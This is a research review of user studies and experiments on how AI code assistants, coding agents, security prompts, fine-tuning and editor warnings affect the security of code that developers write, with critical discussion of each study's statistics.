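Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a series of short tasks that they described as security-related. Everyone could search the web. The researchers randomly gave 33 of them an assistant based on codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI code model, and the other 14 worked without one. Reviewers then judged every answer by hand. The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks that the team analysed:

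| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a SQL table (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

On the encryption task, about half of the assisted group submitted an insecure solution, such as one with an unsafe cipher or mode, compared with 2 of the 14 people in the control group (p = 0.017). In one case the assistant used a mode that can detect tampering, but its code didn't return the tag the recipient needs to check for it. The participant assumed the tag was unnecessary and submitted the code without it.

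Perry and colleagues conclude that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code, which is a stronger claim than their statistics support. When they combined the five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the odds of a secure answer were 0.53 times as high with the assistant as without it (95% confidence interval about 0.28 to 1.02, p = 0.056). In separate regressions for each task, the assistant had no significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

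The SQL result also depends on a figure that the paper reports inconsistently. According to the text, one person in the control group (7%) wrote code open to SQL injection, a significantly lower rate than the assisted group's 36% (p = 0.041). The paper's table of results implies three people, in which case the difference would not be significant.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found almost no effect. They gave 58 people, nearly all students, two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. Programmers manage memory by hand in C, and small errors can let an attacker crash or take over a program. Half of the participants got completions in their editor from code-cushman-001, a less capable OpenAI model than the one in Perry and colleagues' study. Three researchers read all the code together, without knowing which group it came from, and marked the flaws.

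The team tested whether the assisted group was worse by more than a set margin. Medical researchers use this kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, to check that a treatment's side effects are tolerable. With *μ* as the average number of severe flaws per line of code, the team looked for evidence that

*μ*(assisted) < 1.10 × *μ*(control)

For functions that compiled, the study ruled out a rate of severe flaws per line at least 10% higher with the assistant (p = 0.04). It narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06), even though the assisted group averaged about 22% fewer severe flaws per line in those functions, so the data must have been very noisy. The result also depends on whether flaws are counted per line or per function. Functions that passed averaged 2.24 severe flaws with the assistant and 2.14 without it.

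For *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), Asare, Asokan and Nagappan had 25 people, 23 of them students, solve two problems in C, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. They asked for secure code and checked each working solution for 11 or 12 types of flaw. A solution with none of these flaws scored 100.

On the easier problem, a login function, the median security score was 81.8 both with and without Copilot. On the harder one, which processed a file of transactions, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.36), and the two averages were less than one flaw apart. To explain the difference, Asare and colleagues suggest that people struggling with a hard problem stop worrying about security, while Copilot's suggestions are as secure as before.

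### Why the early results differ

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues | Asare and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model or product | codex-davinci-002 | code-cushman-001 | GitHub Copilot |
| Participants | 47, mostly students | 58, nearly all students | 25, mostly students |
| Tasks | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | One linked list in C | Two functions in C |
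| Time | Two hours in total | Two weeks | One hour per task |
| Form of help | Separate window, copy and paste | Completions in the editor | Completions in the editor |
| Measure | Share of secure answers | Severe flaws per line | Share of listed flaws avoided |

The difference in tasks is the most likely explanation. When a program encrypts or signs a message, its security can depend on a single choice of library or mode, and the assistant often got that choice wrong. In a linked list in C, every function has several pointers and lengths to check, and both groups missed many of these checks. Sandoval notes that a high error rate in both groups can hide a difference between them, and that the result could be reversed for a web application, where injection and login flaws are more common.

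In the C study, code that the model wrote without human help had 2.0 severe flaws per compiled function, about the same as the control group's 2.1. In the assisted group, people wrote 60% of the code themselves and introduced 63% of the flaws. Mixing two sources with similar error rates shouldn't change the total much. But the assistant did spread some individual mistakes. Sandoval and colleagues traced one memory error, storing a pointer to an item's name instead of copying the name, in 24 assisted programs. In 17 of them, the error first appeared in a suggestion.

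Perry and colleagues also saw no clear harm on their C task and note that this agrees with the shopping-list study. But the task is weak evidence about code written with an assistant, because their assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go, and no participant copied its output directly.

Differences in participants and models explain less. Most participants in all three experiments were students, and the experiment with the more capable of the two OpenAI models had the worse result. It may have mattered whether participants pasted in whole solutions or accepted code a line at a time, but none of the experiments compared the two.

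The papers' findings may also conflict less than their summaries do. All three sets of findings would be compatible with assistants doing moderate harm to security on cryptographic tasks and almost no harm on memory management. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes results in this area as fragmented and dependent on each study's design.

### Professionals using Copilot for TLS and OAuth

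In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 44 professional Java developers, recruited through the website Freelancer, on security APIs. Each wrote two programs, one with Copilot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and one without any AI tool. One task was to open a TLS connection to a server. The other was to use Google's OAuth library in a desktop application that counts a user's unread Gmail messages. For each task, 22 people had Copilot and 22 didn't. Everyone could search the web and knew that the researchers would judge both function and security.

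Copilot helped people finish faster on both tasks and more often on the OAuth task. All 44 participants completed the TLS task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 people (91%) succeeded with Copilot, in an average of 23 minutes. Without it, 10 of 22 (45%) succeeded, in an average of 62 minutes.

Security hardly changed. Every program that the team analysed, with or without Copilot, contained API misuse:

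| Misuse | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *TLS task (22 programs each)* | | |
| Outdated or unspecified TLS version | 19 | 18 |
| Accepts every certificate | 2 | 1 |
| No hostname verification | 22 | 22 |
| *OAuth task* | | |
| No state parameter | all | all |
| No PKCE | all | all |
| Unencrypted connection | 2 | 0 |

An unspecified TLS version counts as misuse here even if the installed version of Java would choose a safe one. The number of programs that accept every certificate may be misleadingly low, because the researchers had already added the server's certificate to each machine's list of trusted certificates, so nobody saw the error message that leads developers to paste in an empty certificate check.

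The missing protections in the OAuth programs are more serious, because a desktop application is a public client, the kind that must use PKCE.

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot didn't add security risk compared with working alone. That is true per program, but the misuse rate was 100% in both conditions, so it couldn't have been higher with Copilot. Copilot did raise the number of working OAuth programs from 10 to 20, all of them insecure. Stack Overflow had similarly helped Android developers finish extra work that was mostly insecure. Outside an experiment, the developers who ran out of time would probably have continued and finished an insecure program later, so the real increase may be smaller.

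The participants rarely asked Copilot about security. Seven mentioned it in a prompt, but five had copied the phrase from the task description. One of the other two asked for a security review of working OAuth code, received several recommendations, and stopped without acting on them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer still contained all three types of TLS misuse, including a function that accepted every certificate, though it included a note to replace that function before real use. When the developer asked it to double-check the security, Copilot restored Java's proper certificate check.

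The researchers then tried the same approach on the 38 chats they still had. At the end of each, they added the request "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices". On the TLS task, Copilot corrected:

- the TLS version in 13 of 14 cases
- the only program that accepted every certificate
- 42% of the missing hostname checks

Copilot recommended a hostname check in nearly half of the cases where it didn't add one. On the OAuth task, it advised developers to protect secrets and tokens, but it neither added nor mentioned the state parameter or PKCE, which were missing from every OAuth program. A general request therefore led GPT-4o to repair only some of the misuse it had written or left in place.

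This part of the study shows what Copilot offers when asked. Good advice may not change the code, as with the developer who ignored the OAuth review. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, also report that explicit security instructions can lead developers with AI assistants towards secure password storage.

### Freelancers using free and paid Gemini

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They recruited 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork and divided them equally into three groups. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and the third used the paid version, Gemini Advanced. Because the experiment compared products, its result can't be attributed to one particular model version.

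The participants completed a small Python web application in which users register, log in and save links to websites. The instructions asked them to pay attention to security. Of the 159 submissions, 138 worked, and two researchers checked those for five types of flaw. A program earned one point for each flaw it avoided:

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
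| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| **Average score out of 5** | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |

Cross-site scripting lets text entered by one user run as code in another user's browser. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended.

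The three groups' scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.077), but this doesn't show that their code was equally secure. The researchers chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, then analysed only the 138 working programs, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect. The odds of avoiding a flaw were 1.54 times as high with paid Gemini as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25), and 1.31 times as high with free Gemini (0.88 to 1.93). The result for paid Gemini would be significant on its own, but its p-value rises to 0.065 after correcting for the three pairwise comparisons.

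These intervals include a wide range of possible benefits and few values that would mean serious harm, at least on this task. To show that the groups were about equal, the researchers would have needed to choose a margin in advance and test against it, as Sandoval and colleagues did.

Programming experience did have a significant effect. According to the paper's text, one standard deviation of extra experience, about five years, multiplied the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.43, but the regression table gives 1.23. Both are smaller than the estimate for paid Gemini, so the results don't show that experience matters and the assistant doesn't. Experience was only weakly correlated with the score (r = 0.2). The researchers assigned the tools at random but couldn't assign experience, and experienced developers may differ from beginners in other ways.

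Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini can't fully replace programming experience, which may well be true, but their analysis doesn't test it directly. If Gemini replaced experience, the gap between experienced and inexperienced developers should be smaller among those who used it, but their statistical model had no term for this difference.

There was also a large difference in password storage that the total score doesn't show. Only 19% of the developers with either version of Gemini stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those without AI. A simple test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.01, without correcting for the five types of flaw examined. The benefit is plausibly real, because newer models almost always choose a slow password hash when a task is about passwords. However, one participant reported that Gemini's first answers stored passwords as plain text.

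Gemini made almost no difference to protection against cross-site request forgery, and only four participants reported taking measures against it. An assistant can't help much when the developer doesn't think of a protection and the model doesn't suggest it, which could also explain the results for the OAuth programs written with Copilot.

### Whether assistants make developers overconfident

The main evidence that developers write less secure code with an assistant comes from Perry and colleagues. On every task, participants with an assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs, although the assisted group's answers were usually less secure. Participants who trusted the assistant more also tended to write less secure code. On the file-access task, those with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared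 with 1.5 for those with secure answers. One participant, unsure what kind of key was needed, said "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

Trust may not have caused the insecure answers. Someone who knows how to restrict file access can recognize a wrong suggestion, so they will both trust the assistant less and write safer code. On the encryption task, participants with security experience directly copied 9% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 22% for those without it.

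Later experiments give less support to the idea that assistants cause overconfidence. On the harder problem in Asare and colleagues' study, people without Copilot were less confident in the security of their code, but they also scored lower, so their lower confidence was roughly justified. In the Gemini experiment, participants rated the security of their own code on average at 5.23 out of 7 without AI, 5.41 with the free version and 5.48 with the paid one. These differences are small, and the actual security scores rose in the same order.

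In the Copilot experiment with professionals, developers recognised 8 of the 44 programs they wrote without Copilot as insecure, and 3 of the 44 they wrote with it. Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these self-assessments, though the lower count with Copilot could be a sign of overconfidence.

The clearest pattern is that developers overestimate their code's security with or without an assistant. The Gemini study's control group rated its code's security above 5 out of 7 but avoided fewer than two of the five flaws on average. An assistant may increase this overconfidence, particularly in people who can't judge its suggestions, but only the study with codex-davinci-002 found strong signs that it does.

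### Developers working with agents

All five experiments used assistants based on models from 2025 or earlier, and none gave developers an agent. The evidence on agents is newer but mostly lacks a control group, so it is harder to tell what the agent changed.

*SWE-chat* (2026) analyses real sessions in which people worked with agents such as Claude Code. In 41% of these sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed (saved to the project's history). These "vibe-coded" commits added vulnerabilities detected by Semgrep at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together. This implies that the jointly written commits added vulnerabilities at only about 1.2 times the human rate.

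This pattern fits the idea that a developer's involvement prevents flaws, but there are other explanations. People chose how much to leave to the agent, and they may leave more to it when building quick prototypes or web applications, where Semgrep has more to flag. Semgrep's alerts are also often wrong.

In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then gave them security-relevant tasks to complete with Gemini CLI, a command-line agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. None mentioned security in their first prompt, not even those who had described the relevant vulnerability a few minutes earlier. Bappy and colleagues conclude that security thinking moves from writing code to reviewing it, where it competes with time pressure. The study had no control group, so it can't show how many of the same engineers would have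 put off security when writing the code themselves.

If security now depends more on review, it matters who reviews the code. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) reports a survey of 162 people who write software mainly by instructing AI. Professionals, novice developers and people with no programming background were similarly aware of the limitations of generated code, but professionals said they checked the output more consistently. Few studies observe this behavior directly, and those that do are small. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) describes four engineers using the agent Cline. The study measured how closely they engaged with the output but did not test whether the code was secure.

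Tests of newer agents working without developers suggest that people also affect the result through the code already in a project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents running GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks with secure or insecure applications alongside. Every agent wrote less secure code next to the insecure applications. Web back ends were on average 3.4% less secure when written alongside insecure applications than when written on their own, and more secure when written alongside secure ones. The effect was modest, but larger when the prompt told the agents to follow the existing code style, a normal request in a professional team.

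## Does an explicit request for security work on developers and on models?

Bappy and colleagues watched 15 engineers, none of whom mentioned security in their first prompt. An obvious remedy is a security instruction, an explicit request to the developer, the model or both that code be secure. Researchers have tested such instructions on developers mainly with one task, storing passwords.

### Students and freelancers

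In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students up to a working day to finish the registration page of a social network in Java. They told ten students to store the passwords securely and didn't mention security to the other ten. Seven of the students without the instruction produced a working program, and all seven stored the passwords in plain text. Seven of the ten students with the instruction hashed the passwords, and four of those followed good industry practice.

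Lack of skill doesn't seem to have been the main reason students without the instruction didn't store passwords securely. In a pilot round, some of these students went back and added secure storage after a questionnaire mentioned it. In the main study, five students without the instruction worked with Spring, a framework that includes a password encoder, and none of them used the encoder.

Students may also take less care in a study than they would at work. Of the 28 students who stored passwords insecurely in this experiment and its 2018 extension, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers for a similar job (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). The security instruction again made a significant difference, and many freelancers who didn't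 receive it submitted code that stored passwords in plain text. Paying €200 instead of €100 had no detectable effect on the final code.

When a freelancer delivered plain-text passwords, the researchers pointed this out, as a client might, and asked, "Could you also store it securely?" They accepted anything that looked like a hash. Some freelancers used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. Only 15 of the 43 freelancers used a salt, according to Sophos News (2019).

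### How the password score works

These studies rate password storage on a scale from 0 to 7. The table shows how two common choices score: a single pass of SHA-256 without a salt, and bcrypt, a slow password hash that normally generates its own random salt.

| Criterion (one point each) | Unsalted SHA-256 | bcrypt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program hashes the password | 1 | 1 |
| It adds a salt | 0 | 1 |
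| The hash is at least 160 bits long | 1 | 1 |
| The hash function repeats often enough | 0 | 1 |
| The salt is random | 0 | 1 |
| The salt is at least 32 bits long | 0 | 1 |
| The hash function is memory-hard | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2** | **6** |

For bcrypt, "often enough" means at least 1,024 repetitions. For PBKDF2, 1,000 repetitions score half a point and 10,000 score a full point. A memory-hard function, such as Argon2, needs a lot of memory for every guess, which makes it hard to try many guesses at once. The researchers treated a score of 6 as good industry practice.

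The scale gives every criterion about the same weight, though some matter much more. A single pass of SHA-256 with a random salt scores 5, and so does PBKDF2 with 65,536 repetitions if its output is only 128 bits long, even though each guess against PBKDF2 takes a thief tens of thousands of times more work. Average scores are therefore only a rough guide to how well the passwords would resist cracking after a theft.

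### The same task with AI assistants

Yardim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 freelancers from Upwork between February and June 2024. The participants knew it was a research study and could use any tools they liked. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 20, which differed only in whether participants were told to use an AI assistant and whether they were told to store the password securely. The researchers later asked anyone whose code stored passwords in a readable form, including Base64, to store them securely.

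| Instruction | Used AI | Got the later request | Mean first score | Mean final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 | 15 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 15 | 17 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Be secure | 11 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Use AI and be secure | 13 | 6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The security instruction worked. On their first submission, 19 of the 40 people who received it scored at least 6, compared with 4 of the 40 who didn't. Both groups with the instruction scored significantly higher than both groups without it, so the instruction was still needed when an assistant was available.

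Developers are poor at predicting whether they would write secure code without being asked. Of the 40 people who received the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely without it. In the two groups that didn't receive it, only 6 of the 38 working first submissions hashed the passwords at all.

The later request also worked. Of the 41 people who got it, 35 submitted a new version, and the average score in the group with no initial instruction rose from 1.3 to 5.2. The other six made no changes, most because they believed their passwords were already safe. Three thought Base64 had encrypted the passwords.

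In the 2024 experiment, people who heard about security only at the end finished with slightly better code than people who heard about it from the start (5.2 compared with 4.6). The 2019 experiment had a similar pattern, with final averages of 3.0 and 2.1. The 2024 gap is small enough to be chance, but it would make sense for a late request to work well, because the developer already has a working program and needs to fix only one thing. However, somebody has to notice the problem first, and a client who sees only the finished website wouldn't notice it.

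### When the secure library won't import

Yardim and colleagues also recorded the screens of 21 students doing the task in a laboratory in 2023, with the same four combinations of instructions. Of the five students told both to use AI and to be secure, four produced a working program that hashed the passwords. Only one of the six told just to be secure did so. The other five never got their programs working, so the assistant may mainly have helped people finish. None of the five students given neither instruction managed to store any user data, so their results can't be used to judge password storage.

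The recordings show how students can fail to pass a security instruction on to the model. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to one student, with a secure example, but the student couldn't import the library. The student then wrote "I cannot add libraries. How would I hash a password" and got SHA-256 without a salt. The code's score on the password scale fell from 6 points to 2. Another student who couldn't import the library asked for a version in pure Java and got SHA-256 with a salt, worth 5 points.

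Both students could have kept the slow hash without adding a library, because Java's standard library includes PBKDF2, which ChatGPT suggested to another student in the same group. But in the new prompt, the first student no longer asked for security, only for a way to hash a password without adding libraries. ChatGPT then offered a weaker method than the one it had just recommended.

Good advice also went unused when the task didn't require security. One student, who had been told only to use AI, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and adopted every suggestion in the answer except bcrypt.

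### Did the assistant improve the scores?

Yardim and colleagues conclude that AI assistants improved password security when combined with a security instruction. Among the freelancers told to use AI and be secure, those who used an assistant averaged 4.6 on their first submission and those who didn't averaged 0.9 (p = 0.014). But participants decided for themselves whether to use AI as instructed. Six of the seven who didn't use it also stored passwords in readable form despite the security instruction, so this group may have paid less attention to the task description.

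The other groups support that explanation. Where the task didn't mention AI, whether people used it didn't indicate how carefully they had read the instructions, and the gap between AI users and non-users almost disappears. In the group told only to be secure, AI users averaged 4.2 on their first submission and non-users averaged 3.7. In the group with no instruction, AI users did slightly worse (1.0 compared with 1.4).

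The fairer comparison is between the randomly assigned groups. First scores were lower with the AI instruction than without it, both for people told to be secure (3.3 versus 4.0) and for people who weren't (0.3 versus 1.3), though neither difference was significant. After the later request, the group told only to use AI still averaged 3.4, compared with 5.2 for the group with no instruction. Yardim and colleagues don't test that difference, but a simple rank test on the individual scores gives a p-value of about 0.02, without correcting for other possible comparisons.

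This isn't good evidence that assistants do harm either. The instruction to use AI only raised the number of people using it from 18 of 40 to 28 of 40, so the groups' AI use differed less than their names suggest.

The second argument for a benefit is that scores were higher than in 2019, when first submissions averaged 0.4 without a security instruction and 1.8 with one. But the freelancers who didn't use AI in 2024 also scored higher, averaging 1.4 and 3.7, so something other than AI must explain at least part of the improvement. The two studies recruited from different websites, and newer tutorials and libraries may have helped everyone.

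These assistants were also much weaker than current ones, so repeating the experiment today might give a different result, though it wouldn't necessarily show a benefit. All 41 password programs in Rashidi's study used a slow hash, but *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* found that in Python, models from 2025 still often used SHA-256 instead of something stronger, such as PBKDF2. For example, a registration program by GPT-4.1 hashes each password with a single pass of salted SHA-256.

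### Security instructions in the model's prompt

A developer told to write secure code may not pass the request on to the model, so researchers can test the model's response by putting the request straight into the prompt. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* compares three ways of doing this against fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples. The researchers used ten unfinished web programs in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, each built around one type of weakness. They asked five models from 2025 to complete each program ten times: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

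The three prompts worked as follows:

- The *negative example* showed the model insecure code and told it not to write anything like it.
- The *checklist* asked for code without security issues and listed practices such as validating input and preventing insecure deserialization (rebuilding objects from untrusted data).
- For the *self-written prompt*, the researchers asked each model to write the best possible prompt for secure code, and then added the result to the task.

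CodeQL searched the programs for weaknesses. The researchers gave each one a severity from 0 to 10, added up the severities and calculated how far the total fell:

reduction = (total severity before − total severity after) ÷ total severity before

| Method | Python | Go | JavaScript | Java |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative example | 19% | 34% | 12% | 12% |
| Checklist | 62% | 42% | 43% | 31% |
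| Self-written prompt | 79% | 59% | 54% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning | 87% | 88% | 70% | 75% |

The figures are averages over the models. GPT-5 is missing from the last row because OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for it.

The comparison that makes fine-tuning look best is unfair. The training examples for each language were secure completions of the same ten programs that made up the test, so the fine-tuned models had in effect seen the answers, while the prompted models had not. A fair test would use programs that are not in the training set.

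The self-written prompt beat the researchers' own checklist in all four languages, and it needs no training and no security knowledge from the developer. This result suggests, as the steering experiment did, that models can often write safer code than they do by default.

The effect depended heavily on the type of weakness. SQL injection almost disappeared, even with the negative example. The checklist and the self-written prompt also eliminated unsafe deserialization in most models. But the checklist removed fewer than half of the hardcoded credentials, and the self-written prompt fixed fewer than half of the cases where the program lacked a rate limit, which stops an attacker from flooding a service with requests. This fits Rashidi's explanation that replacing a library call is easier than adding something the program never had.

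Input validation alerts were the hardest to remove with prompts, but some of them look false. In one printed Java example, CodeQL reports poor input validation on the line that passes a user's email address to a parameterized query, which is already the safe form. If a correct program triggers the alert, no prompt can remove it without making the code worse. Input validation alerts made up more than 40% of the findings in Java and JavaScript, which may be why the prompts seemed to work less well in those languages.

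For roughly a fifth of the combinations of task, language and model, the prompts also produced programs with a type of weakness that none of the original programs for that combination had. With fine-tuning, the share was about a tenth. Some of these new weaknesses are probably due to chance, since running the original prompt another ten times would also turn up some, and the researchers didn't measure how many. But others clearly came from the attempted repair. Models that added input checks sometimes wrote search patterns so inefficient that an attacker could stall the program with a carefully chosen input.

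Some programs also stopped working properly. The researchers had another model write functional tests and ran them on the code from before and after each change. These are some of the larger differences:

| Model and language | Prompt | Tests passed: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, JavaScript | Negative example | 97% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, Go | Self-written prompt | 67% → 48% |
| GPT-5, Python | Checklist | 96% → 83% |
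| GPT-4.1, Java | Checklist | 93% → 96% |

Many other combinations lost little. The study doesn't report how many programs were both secure and working, which a developer would need to know to choose between the prompts.

### Naming the threat

A request to "make it secure" leaves the model or the developer to work out what could go wrong, while a specific request names the threat or the defence, for example by asking for a parameterized query. Some of the earlier evidence suggests that specific requests work better. After a request for a "secure" solution had failed, Firouzi and Ghafari got safe encryption code from GPT-3.5 in more cases by pointing to the offending line. In the Copilot experiment, the OAuth protections were still missing after a general review request.

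The fine-tuning study includes a small direct comparison between specific prompts, which named the defence, and the self-written prompt. It covered three models, three of the ten tasks and two languages. For a task that handled files, the specific prompt told the model to use a particular library function to make the file path safe and not to show error details to outside users. In Python, the specific prompts reduced total severity by 70% to 73%, depending on the model. In Java, the result ranged from a 37% reduction to a 12% increase. The self-written prompt did about as well or better in both languages.

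Specific requests may still work better than general ones, because the researchers counted every weakness in the program, including those the specific prompt didn't mention. An instruction about file paths could work perfectly and leave most of the total unchanged. The self-written prompt may not have been general either, since a model asked for a comprehensive prompt may well list many specific threats. To settle the question, researchers would need to count the named weakness separately.

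To make a specific request, a developer also has to know what to ask for. *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers can learn this. Twelve professional developers used GPT-5.2 to build parts of a user-management system in Java, including login, password reset and administrator roles. They then received security training and built comparable features from the same starting point.

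The training taught them to think about where in a system each defence belongs, such as the web framework's settings or the application's own rules. It also gave them a structure for their prompts, which were to state what the code should do, which language and framework versions it would run on, who may do what, how to treat input and errors, and what security assumptions apply.

Two reviewers examined all 24 programs by hand. They combined the confirmed weaknesses into a score, where *C*, *H*, *M* and *L* are the numbers of critical, high, medium and low-severity weaknesses:

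*S* = 4*C* + 3*H* + 2*M* + *L*

The total over all developers fell from 432 to 267, and the number of critical weaknesses from 24 to 5. Nine developers improved, two stayed the same and one got worse (p = 0.006). The effect varied a great deal by type of weakness:

| Type of weakness | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorization and access to other users' data | 30 | 14 |
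| Authentication, credential rules and account recovery | 47 | 26 |
| Logging, errors and exposed information | 28 | 20 |
| Sensitive data, secrets and cryptography | 16 | 15 |
| Sessions and browser trust | 8 | 8 |
| Availability and resistance to abuse | 13 | 15 |

The largest improvements came in the areas the training emphasised. A model has no information about who may open which document unless somebody supplies it, so it makes sense that stating the access rules helped. Secrets and cryptography, the category closest to API misuse, hardly changed. Kharma and colleagues suggest that these weaknesses depend more on framework defaults and on expertise that a structured prompt doesn't supply.

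The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the prompts. Everyone did the untrained session first, so some of the gain may be practice at building a similar system with the same model. No group did the task twice without training, and none learned only to add "make it secure". The study used functional tests only to check that a program was fit to review. If people finished fewer features the second time, the number of weaknesses could have fallen for that reason alone.

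Both approaches still rely on somebody including the request every time, and the student who couldn't import bcrypt shows how easily the request can get lost in a conversation. Many coding agents can read a project rule file, which contains instructions that apply to every session. A team could write its access rules and preferred security libraries there once, so developers don't have to remember them. All the experiments above put the request in the task or the prompt, so they don't show whether an agent would still follow such a rule many steps later, after its first choice of library has failed.

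## Do warnings stop insecure code from being accepted?

A security instruction works only if somebody remembers to give it. When Yardim and colleagues asked freelancers at the end of a job to fix insecure password storage, most did, but a researcher had to read the code first. A security warning automates that step with a message that identifies a particular piece of code as unsafe while it is being written.

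A useful warning points to the unsafe line, explains the risk and offers a safe replacement. One about RC4, an outdated cipher, might look like this:

```
WARNING   RC4 is a weak encryption algorithm.
Where     notes.py, line 12:  cipher = ARC4.new(key)
Risk      Somebody who intercepts the data may be able to read it.
Instead   Use AES in CTR mode. Example: ...
```

People use the word "warning" for three designs that work quite differently:

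| | Caveat in the assistant's reply | Warning from the editor, library or website | Check that blocks the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where it comes from | The model that wrote the code | A separate program with fixed rules or a trained classifier | A separate program that runs before the code joins the project |
| When it appears | With the code, if at all | While the developer writes, runs or copies the code | When the developer or agent submits the code |
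| If nobody acts on it | The unsafe code stays | The unsafe code stays | The project rejects the code |

Most experiments on developers have tested the second design.

### A warning built into the library

Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, modified PyCrypto, a Python encryption library. When a program calls a weak cipher, a weak hash function or ECB mode, the modified library finds the file and line that made the call and prints a warning in the terminal. Besides the parts in the example above, the warning includes instructions for switching it off and links to further reading. The warning comes from the library, so it works with any editor.

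Fifty-three Python developers, averaging 16 years' experience, completed two tasks. One was to encrypt a text, and the other was to create a key and store it in a password-protected file. The warning appeared for 11 solutions, and the developers made 8 of them secure (73%). Of 22 comparable solutions written with the ordinary library, only 1 became secure. Other figures in the paper suggest that only 13 of those 22 would have triggered a warning, but the difference would still be significant if the rate were 1 in 13 (p ≈ 0.002).

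Five more people saw a warning and then quit the study. Many others quit without seeing one, so the warning may not be why these five left. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate to 8 of 16.

The larger limitation is that half of the insecure solutions written with the modified library (11 of 22) never triggered a warning. Some used a predictable initialization vector, which the library didn't check for, and four people used public-key encryption, which the warnings didn't cover. A library can easily detect a call to RC4, but detecting whether a key is random or typed into the source code is much harder because it receives only the bytes. Newer models rarely choose short keys or outdated algorithms but still hardcode secrets, so warnings of this kind would probably miss many of their mistakes.

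The recommended replacements weren't always safe either. For weak ciphers, the library suggested AES in CTR mode, which hides the data but doesn't detect tampering. In five of the eight repairs, the developer chose CBC mode instead, which doesn't detect tampering either. Two of these developers seem to have done so because they couldn't get the suggested code to run. For MD5, the library suggested SHA-512, which is also a fast hash and therefore unsuitable for passwords.

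### What developers say they want

Gorski, Acar and colleagues (2020), in *Listen to Developers!*, showed the PyCrypto warning to 25 professional developers in four focus groups. Most found it far too long for a terminal, where it appears among all the other messages a program prints. One developer, whose project produced a couple of thousand warnings, didn't want a page of text for each.

Before seeing that warning, the developers had sketched their own. All 23 sketches had a short title, and most had colour, the location of the code, a link and a label such as "WARNING". Only six suggested an alternative to the unsafe code. Some developers doubted that a library could know which replacement would suit their program. Others worried that they would copy a suggestion too quickly, including one who imagined thinking "aha, here is the solution, I don't need to think about it". They were happier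 to have explanations and sample code in an editor, where they could open the details when they wanted.

These are preferences, and the study didn't test whether shorter warnings lead to safer code. The long version had worked in 8 of 11 cases, but the people in that experiment saw it while doing two short tasks. Several focus group members said they would ignore a warning at first and concentrate on getting the program to work.

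### Quick fixes in the editor

Nguyen, Wermke and colleagues (2017), in *A Stitch in Time*, tested warnings that appear as the developer types. Their tool, FixDroid, is an add-on for Android Studio, the standard editor for Android apps. It checks for 13 problems, including ECB mode, constant keys and a hostname check that accepts everything. For some of these, it offers a quick fix that replaces the unsafe code with one click.

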